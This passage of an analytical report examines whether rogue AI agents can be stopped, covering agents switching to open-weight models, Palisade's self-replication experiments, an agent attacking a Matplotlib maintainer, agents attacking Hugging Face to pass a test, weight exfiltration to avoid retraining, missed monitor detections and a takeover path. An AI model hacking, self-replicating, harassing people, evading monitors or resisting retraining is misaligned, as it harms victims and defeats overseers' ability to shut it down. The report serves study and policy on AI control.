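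This is weak evidence about a few dozen clusters on rented servers. Vermeer chose to examine measures with global reach and left out local ones, such as cutting power to a data centre. He expects local measures to work better than a nuclear pulse where authorities can identify specific targets. An agent that still depends on cloud companies, electricity and human repair workers is also much easier to stop than the AI in his scenario.

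Local measures require somebody to know where the copies are. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who or what was behind the attack, and Hugging Face had the same need in July 2026.

Closing every cluster would not delete stored copies of the weights. Barnett describes verifiable deletion of a model's weights as an unsolved problem, even for a developer that cooperates fully, because ordinary training leaves so many copies. For a stolen model it would be harder still. A drive holding 1 TB of weights uses no power and sends no traffic, and anyone who found it could rent a server and start the model again.

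## Replacing the hosted model with an open-weight one

An agent that loses access to its provider's model could keep running by switching to an open-weight one. It wouldn't have to break through the provider's security to steal the weights, so there would be no theft to detect. But a different model would then choose its actions, so the agent might pursue different goals or be less capable.

### What carries over

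With a scaffold such as OpenClaw, the switch works roughly as follows.

1. A person, or the agent while it still has a working model, downloads the weights to a machine with enough memory and starts a program that runs the model and answers requests, as a provider's API would.
2. That person or agent changes the scaffold's settings so that it sends its requests to this machine.
3. On the next cycle, the scaffold builds its prompt from the same files as before, and the new model chooses the next action.

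All Things Open calls the model in OpenClaw "an interchangeable module". Most of what makes one OpenClaw agent different from another is in ordinary text files. According to *Agents Unleashed*, these files describe the user, the agent's identity and the rules it should follow, and also hold its memory. An open-weight model that replaces the hosted one gets all these files, and the scaffold can still use any passwords and keys it has stored.

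An unwanted aim that comes from those files will probably survive the switch. In the story by von Wendt and colleagues, the agent's goal of raising its benchmark scores is part of the program around the model, so any model that follows instructions well would keep pursuing it. The agents in that story can therefore move between big closed models and medium-sized open ones and remain the same threat.

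An aim that comes from training, however, does not automatically carry over to a replacement model. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's goals come from the way OpenBrain trained it. If Agent-4's scaffold sent its requests to a downloaded model, that model would read Agent-4's notes but have no reason to share its goals. It might follow the notes as instructions, or it might refuse. So a story about an AI with goals of its own usually needs the AI's weights to get out, as Clippy's and Sable's do.

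A real agent's behavior often depends on both its prompt and its model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to pass a test given in their prompt, but most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. With another model, they would have had the same task but might have given up much sooner.

### Palisade's replication experiment

Palisade Research has tested whether agents can install an open-weight model on a machine they have broken into. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a single prompt with instructions to break into a particular server and set up a working copy there, consisting of a model, the scaffold and the configuration files.

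In the main version, the agent and its target ran in separate containers (isolated software environments) on one GPU server. The target was a web application with one security flaw. Without help, the agent had to find the flaw, use it to get a login, take control of the machine, copy the weights, install the software that runs them and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

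The Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT couldn't do this because Anthropic and OpenAI keep those models' weights on their own servers, so the researchers stored the weights of Qwen3.5-122B on the starting machine for Claude and GPT to copy. The number before the "B" in each Qwen name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.

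| Model that made the attempt | Weights it copied | Runs it refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
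| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% in one year. Both figures are for Claude installing a Qwen model, not copying itself. Among models that copied their own weights, Qwen3.6-27B had the highest success rate, at 33%.

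Claude improved mostly at copying and running the model, rather than at hacking. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 of its runs but copied the weights in only eight. Opus 4.6 copied them in 35 of 36 and usually got the model running as well. Moving a very large file and setting up a model server is tedious work with many chances for small mistakes, and newer models are much better at it. That skill would be just as useful to an agent on a server it had rented honestly.

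While Opus 4.6 was attacking the server, it was still running in a data centre and answering through an API, so Anthropic could have stopped it at any moment before it finished. Once the copy was running, Anthropic could do nothing about it, but the copy was a weaker model, Qwen3.5-122B, with the same instructions. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of the runs it didn't refuse and 7% of all its runs, so an agent that escaped this way would lose most of its skill at making further copies.

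The switch can also leave the agent with a model that refuses the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of its runs against the first target, and copies of it refused in none of their runs against the second and 78% against the third. Air and colleagues found that these refusals depended on the wording of the task, and anyone with the weights can remove a model's safety training by training it further. Refusals would therefore stop some agents by chance, but they wouldn't stop a person who had trained a model not to refuse.

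Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned after the study that a rogue AI would soon be able to take its own weights out and copy itself to thousands of computers, Futurism reports. The Claude and GPT runs didn't test whether a model could take out its own weights. Some models do seem to act to preserve their weights. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. A model trying to preserve its own weights would gain nothing by installing Qwen.

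### From one copy to thousands

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented four machines from three cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with one prompt. It broke into the second machine and installed itself there, and the copies did the same on the third and fourth, exploiting a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. In the container version of the test, copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third, excluding refusals.

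Most copies received their weights directly from the previous machine. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face instead, although nobody had suggested this. An agent that does this only has to send out its scaffold and notes, which are tiny compared with a model. Limiting outgoing data, as RAND suggests, would make a developer's own weights harder to steal but would hardly slow down this kind of move.

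The simulator Palisade published with the study gives an upper bound of about 13,000 copies within twelve hours. That is close to what steady doubling would produce. Each step in the chain across the four machines took about 54 minutes, and if every copy made another at that pace, one agent would become about 11,000 in twelve hours.

The number of copies doubles each round only if every attempt succeeds. If each attempt still took 54 minutes but only one in three worked, as with Qwen3.6-27B, the number would grow by a third each round and reach about 47 after twelve hours. Even that assumes the copies never run out of machines to break into.

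Each target needs a GPU with enough memory. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have such GPUs and are both reachable and vulnerable. They didn't test this search, because the prompt named the target. Their targets also had no firewall, intrusion detection or other defences, and each stored a login to the whole machine where the web application could reach it, which real websites rarely do.

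Experts interviewed for the Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw the study more as a preview of AI-powered hacking tools than of an AI breaking loose. That seems right, since every agent was explicitly instructed to replicate. But the instructions were in the prompt, which each copy passed on to the next, so a person who wanted to release such an agent would only have to write them once.

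Defenders could look for the transfer of about 119 GB of data needed to copy Qwen3.5-122B, or for the GPU that the new copy keeps busy. But companies that work with AI move that much data and keep GPUs busy every day. A replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder.

### What the agent loses

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. An agent that lost its hosted model could therefore switch to an open one roughly as capable as what the leading companies offered several months earlier.

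Four months can still make a large difference to one task. Claude's success rate in Palisade's test rose from 16% with Opus 4.5 to 81% with Opus 4.6, three months later. Losing a few months of progress could ruin a plan that depends on something the newest models have only just learned to do, but it might barely affect an agent that is sending fraudulent emails or doing simple programming jobs.

The gap between closed and open models also means that cutting off an agent's API access can delay it, even if it can switch to an open-weight model. An agent that is dangerous only with the best closed model would stop being dangerous until open models caught up, and providers and governments would have those months to find it. They would not have that time if the agent were already dangerous with an available open-weight model.

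Both estimates are about the best open models, and most of those need a server. A model of about 1 TB needs eight large GPUs, which an agent or its operator would normally have to rent. Qwen3.5-122B needs two data-centre GPUs, at $5–8 an hour. The smaller Qwen models that succeeded in Palisade's test ran on one GPU, at $1–2 an hour. A rental company could turn off the machine in all these cases.

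A model running on a home computer doesn't depend on a rental company. Air and colleagues argue that their two smaller models can run on consumer hardware, because both are below the 40 billion parameters that Epoch AI uses as the limit for a high-end gaming GPU, but they ran their own tests on a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.6-27B take up 54 GB, more than the 32 GB on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card. Compressing the weights to one byte per parameter reduces them to 27 GB, which fits but leaves little room for the agent's history. Stronger compression leaves more room but may make the model worse.

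In February 2026, Ars Technica suggested that hobbyists might be able to run a model as good as Opus 4.5 on their own hardware within a year or two. Opus 4.5 is now eleven months old, which is longer than the gap that either Epoch AI or the UK AI Security Institute found, so the best open models, which run on servers, have probably caught up with it. The evidence for home computers is mixed. Qwen3.6-27B produced working copies in 33% of its runs, against 16% for Opus 4.5, and on that measure the forecast seems to have come true already.

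The comparison favors the smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, because it had less data to copy and could hand the copying to a second agent with a fresh memory, while Opus 4.5 had to do everything in one session and install a model that needs two GPUs. Opus 4.5 also took control of its target in all 37 runs, but Qwen3.6-27B did so in only 28 of 48. The test doesn't show that a local model already matches Opus 4.5 at most kinds of work, though one plausibly could within the forecast's two years.

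### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a person to take part in every contribution. The agent then published a 1,100-word post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice. It later posted an apology and kept offering code to other projects.

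In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh concludes that no central party could shut down agents like MJ Rathbun, and points out that the big AI companies' safeguards are no help against open models on personal computers. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* also describes such agents as running independently of AI companies. This is true of an agent that uses a local model, but at the time nobody outside knew whether MJ Rathbun did. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* records that neither the operator nor the model had been identified.

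The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and told him that the agent ran on a virtual machine. The operator had also switched it between several models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything it did. Shambaugh doesn't name the models. If companies were serving all of them, they could have stopped the agent by acting together, but each would have had to connect an angry blog post with one customer's requests.

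The operator, who was anonymous and wanted to see what would happen, could have stopped the agent without anyone's help but left it running for six days after the attack. GitHub, the site where the agent offered its code, could have closed its account. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as evidence and asked the operator to shut the agent down. The agent then went quiet.

The case is also a small example of an agent that kept its character across different models. MJ Rathbun's instructions were in a file called SOUL.md, which included the line "Don't stand down", an instruction to support free speech, and a statement that these files were the agent's memory. Every model the operator chose would have received the same text. The operator didn't know when some of those lines had appeared, and as Shambaugh explains, an OpenClaw agent can edit this file itself.

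The agent may not have acted alone. GitHub's records show it working day and night for 59 hours, with the attack about eight hours in, which fits an autonomous program. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that it wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that an owner could easily tell it to. Without knowing which model wrote the post, nobody can say whether a different model would have refused.

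### Stopping an agent without its provider

If an agent has no provider that can cut off its access, website operators might still be able to stop it by putting text on the pages it reads. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested this on agents that browse the web. The second page each agent visited contained a message meant to make it stop, and they measured how often the agent gave up a harmful task. The method needs no access to the model or the machine it runs on, so they could also try it on a version of Qwen without safety training.

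The messages worked only some of the time, and their success depended heavily on the model. None of them spared agents with harmless tasks, so a website that used one would turn away its visitors' shopping assistants along with the rogue agents. These results are also an upper limit, because every agent that hadn't already refused its task was certain to read the message, while a real agent might never visit the page. Lee and colleagues present the messages as a starting point for research, and the messages can't replace a provider that can refuse every request.

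### Defenders who need open models

In July 2026, Hugging Face's responders wanted AI to help them analyse an attack on the company, but the hosted models refused, presumably because the records were full of the attackers' commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. This also kept the records, which could contain stolen credentials, inside the company.

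The rules that make a hosted model less useful to a rogue agent can also make it refuse to help the agent's victims. Providers could make such refusals rarer by approving incident responders in advance, but a small organisation is unlikely to have applied before its first serious attack, and it will need help within hours.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to think about this trade-off. If a developer withholds a model, attackers and defenders each look for something equally good. Suppose a group finds a substitute at a constant rate of *λ* per year. Its chance of having one after *t* years is 1 − *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>. Publishing the weights raises that chance to 1, so publication adds

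*e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>

Commey starts with yearly rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they would wait an average of about 1.05 and 1.43 years for a substitute. After one year, the attackers would have a 61% chance of having one and the defenders 50%. Publication at that point would raise the attackers' chance by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50, so defenders would gain more.

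The values are illustrative, and Commey doesn't conclude that publication is usually better. Less skilled attackers gain almost the full benefit of publication because they would hardly ever find a substitute. The developer also can't recall the weights if publishing them turns out to be wrong. A rogue agent that has lost its provider can use any model it can download and run, so it also gains whenever a new release is better than the open models already available.

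Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* goes further and argues that agents which pay for their own computers are inevitable, so people may need more open models to defend themselves. Some of these agents could work in groups that combine models from different companies, such as Claude and DeepSeek, and rent from dozens of cloud providers. If Anthropic revoked access to Claude, the rest of the group could carry on. The essay doesn't really show that this future is inevitable, and its best argument for hope is that large models cost money to run. Better small models would weaken that limit for both the agents and the people defending against them.

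As a compromise, a developer could give selected defenders a head start by sharing a model with them before publishing the weights. In Commey's mathematical model, this gives defenders a lead only if they finish installing their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need three months on average, attackers find substitutes at an average rate of 0.95 per year, and the weights are published six months after defenders get access, the defenders have about a 74% chance of being ready in time. With a one-month head start, the chance drops to about 27%.

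## Whether the provider would use the off-switch

A provider can refuse an agent's requests only if the agent runs on a hosted model rather than an open-weight one, and somebody at the provider still has to decide to do it. On 27 June 2026, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the agents that had set off an alert, but they let the evaluation continue.

AI companies stopped a good deal of work later that summer, but nearly all of it was their own research. Paying customers lost access to a leading model in only one clear case in 2026, because of a US government order that was unrelated to any rogue agent.

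### What weighs against stopping

Stopping a single task does a provider little harm. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI planned to release its Astra model with monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically halt anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues, while a task sent through the API stops. OpenAI expects the monitors to halt some legitimate work too, including long-running agent tasks, but a customer who loses one task can usually start it again.

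Some businesses can stop agents themselves. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The product also blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft makes the strong claim, about its own product, that a halt order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

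Withdrawing a whole model is far more expensive. The provider loses revenue, and its customers lose whatever they have built on the model. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, a note by the law firm Steptoe on the government order of June 2026, warns that a team that relies on one model could lose it indefinitely and without notice. If a hospital or a power company depended on the model, withdrawing it could itself do serious harm.

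The provider may also have to decide before it knows whether an alarm is real. Suppose the alarm is real with probability *p*, the agent would do harm worth *L* if it carried on, and stopping it costs *C*. If stopping prevents all of the harm, it is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*

If withdrawing a model for a day costs $50 million and a rogue agent would do $1 billion of harm, the provider should withdraw the model whenever an alarm has more than a 5% chance of being real. But most of the harm would fall on other people. If the company expected to pay only a tenth of it, through lawsuits and lost reputation, withdrawing the model would save it money on average only when that chance was above 50%.

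These amounts are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds would exist with any others. The gap grows if the agent has other ways to reach a model. If cutting off access prevented only half of the harm, society's threshold would rise to 10%, and the company would gain nothing by acting even if it were certain. Laws that made companies pay for more of the damage would bring the thresholds closer together.

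Competition is another reason a provider might keep a model running. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled this back in February 2026, in a policy update that discusses what happens when one developer pauses to add safety measures. A careful company that stops alone may fall behind a careless one. This argument is much stronger against a year-long pause in research than against withdrawing a model for a day.

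Developers could reduce the problem by agreeing to stop together. Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause when a model fails. In August 2026, the leading companies signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI development. But Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, although both were releasing some models more slowly and OpenAI had paused some work.

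### A suspension that Anthropic opposed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of security partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

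Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this justified withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases. It later tested several other models, some much weaker, and found that each could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so other researchers can check it.

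The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

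Although the concern was that a person would misuse the model, the episode is the best test so far of how fast a provider can turn off a model for everyone. Both models were off by the next day, whereas OpenAI took ten days in July to shut down every version in its research model's family.

The suspension would have done less to stop a particular agent. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and a scaffold with a list of fallback models could have switched to one of them immediately. Steptoe's advice to avoid letting anything critical depend on a single model is sensible, but it will probably make such lists more common, and if enough customers follow it, the next suspension will stop fewer agents.

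### Would catching an AI in the act be enough?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubted that a provider would stop using a model it caught trying to escape. In his 2024 post *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, he imagined that some staff would want to stop using the company's best model after such an attempt. Their colleagues could reply that the model was imitating stories about escaping AIs from its training data, or that one strange episode proves little about a system that does useful work all day. They could also argue that competitors with similar models would carry on.

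Redwood Research's later post, *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, considers developers that knowingly deploy a scheming model (one that secretly works against them). It still finds it plausible that they would at least spend far more on reducing the risk.

The events of 2026 allow a partial test of this. The table lists the main stops, including the suspension of Fable 5 for comparison.

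| When | What stopped | Who decided | Effect on paying customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government | Customers lost both models |
| From late July | Work in OpenAI's research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use internet-connected tools | OpenAI | None |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | OpenAI | A later release |
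| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI | None immediately |
| Disclosed at the end of August | Some of Anthropic's cyber evaluations and training environments | Anthropic | None reported |
| After 20 September | OpenAI's tool-using work with its most capable models | OpenAI | None reported |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at tasks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused this training for two weeks to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller experiments and work on customer products continued.

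OpenAI did more than one would expect from Shlegeris's argument. It quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and it held back its largest training run until 39 days after connecting the attack to its own agents. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the monitored work. OpenAI made these decisions itself and says the cost and delay to its research were great.

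However, GPT-5.6 Sol remained on sale. Some Sol agents had taken part in the attack, reproduced one of the exploits and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI states in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the events didn't affect the availability of its products. It later built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

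OpenAI justifies continuing to sell Sol by saying that customers use it with safeguards that would have prevented the attack. The company's own tests support this, and withdrawing Sol might well have been an overreaction. But a developer can make the same argument after almost any incident, because incidents tend to happen where some safeguard is missing. Someone outside the company would have to check whether the safeguard works.

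OpenAI could also act more easily than the company in Shlegeris's example could. The research model had no customers, so OpenAI lost no sales by quarantining it. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it entirely internal. The agents were trying to get better test scores, which suggested a fault in training that the company could try to fix. If an AI had hidden its goals for months, its developer would have no obvious way to fix it and would have to consider a much longer pause.

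The day after OpenAI's announcement, Axios reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. By the end of August, Anthropic had disclosed that it had also halted some cyber evaluations and paused some training environments. Both companies have thus been willing to interrupt research, but neither withdrew a model from its customers on its own initiative after these incidents.

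Despite OpenAI's new precautions, an agent in a training run queried an outside chatbot on 20 September, and OpenAI later paused tool-using work with its most capable models. If that incident was the main reason for the pause, the company had become much quicker to pause than it was on 27 June. An outside chatbot also gives an agent a second way to reach a model, though there is no sign that this agent was looking for one.

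### Agents inside the developer

All of OpenAI's pauses involved agents that the company ran itself, so there was no customer account to close. Outsiders often do not know that such an agent exists, and the people who must agree to stop it may be the ones whose research depends on it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed the risk of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It defines a rogue deployment as a group of agents that runs autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust against attempts to find and remove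 them.

A small rogue deployment would probably not survive if the developer had a reason to search for it seriously. METR expected agents to get substantially better at resisting removal within months. It made that forecast before the July attack, and it had examined no models from after March.

The companies took part voluntarily, which limited what METR could publish. Each company could remove or anonymise details, and could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its private information. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were hard to prove and not very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies, but it stands by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which is a clear improvement on some earlier arrangements.

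Cotra, one of the investigators of the July attack, later gave her personal view that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months before, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Earlier cases mostly involved a single agent editing a test or finding an answer file. In July, hundreds of agents worked together, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

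She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027. She considers the following path from there to a takeover plausible.

1. The hidden agents weaken the systems that are supposed to detect them.
2. The company trains more capable models, and the agents recruit these models too.
3. The company hands over more of its work to AI, until the agents in effect control it and the development of later models.
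4. Governments and armed forces have come to depend on the same models, so the agents can seize power.

Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the ability to set up the hidden deployment, and she doesn't predict a takeover by then. Her "more than 50%" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. The later steps require a long series of failures by the developer. A lasting rogue deployment would also have to survive routine interruptions, such as the one that seems to have ended most of the July agents' runs before OpenAI knew about the attack.

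Her strongest point is her suspicion that the July agents could easily have tried to fool people instead of the automated scorer. The developer might then never consider cutting off their access, as in the stories where an AI keeps its developer's trust.

A provider's monitoring may miss a rogue agent. Axios reports on a test in which Anthropic's monitoring system had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed to be difficult, and the test dates from the time of Claude Opus 4.6. Still, a company with a monitor like that can't conclude that nothing is wrong just because it has seen no alerts.

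A complete stop could also remove part of the defence. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the company suspected a hidden group of agents and paused every model, it would lose its best tools for finding them. If it kept some models running, it would have to be sure that those weren't part of the group. It could prepare by keeping an older, trusted model on separate machines to do the search.

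Since the July attack, OpenAI has been writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In the long term, it wants to go beyond the 30-minute rule, with a fully automatic shutdown in severe cases. People would then make the difficult choice in advance, when they set the thresholds, instead of arguing about it at night with an experiment at stake, though they could still set the thresholds too high.

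### Who else could order a stop

If the developer won't cut off access, a government might be able to force it to. Some of the measures in the table are law, and others are only proposals.

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | In force, and used in June 2026 | Access to a model by foreign nationals |
| The EU's AI Act | In force, with powers over general-purpose models that apply since August 2026 | A model's availability on the EU market |
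| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | A developer's ability to carry out a "full shutdown" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the US Congress | A developer's ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in the US Congress | Reports of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents |
| Licensed AI chips | Proposed by a think tank in 2024 | Whether a chip runs at all |

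*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the June order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The order worked as a complete off-switch only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. If companies start verifying nationality, as the firm suggests they may need to, a similar order would leave American customers' agents running. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a fair and open process, which it thinks the June order lacked.

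Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market. A company could hardly ignore the loss of such a large market, but customers elsewhere could keep using the model. This power would probably not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, like the one behind most of the July attack.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a very large model, to be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control. The requirement didn't cover copies that had left the developer's control, which no developer could have promised to shut down.

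The July attack led to new calls in Washington for a kill switch. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill by Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require frontier AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an imminent or catastrophic emergency. The requirement is reasonable, and it might have shortened the ten days OpenAI needed to find every version of its model. But OpenAI could already stop the evaluation on 27 June.

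Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act might have made more difference at that point. It would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. A report on the alert of 27 June would have been due by 4 July, a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI might not have recognised the alert as something it had to report, since its staff didn't think it was serious enough to stop the run.

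The licensed chips would go further than any of these laws. The Center for a New American Security proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. Whoever issued the licences could stop an agent running inside a developer, or a stolen model on a rented server, without the machine owner's cooperation. According to Axios, versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank believes they need much better protection against tampering. It also believes that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all of those chips include the technology. The many chips already in use would not be covered unless their owners replaced them.
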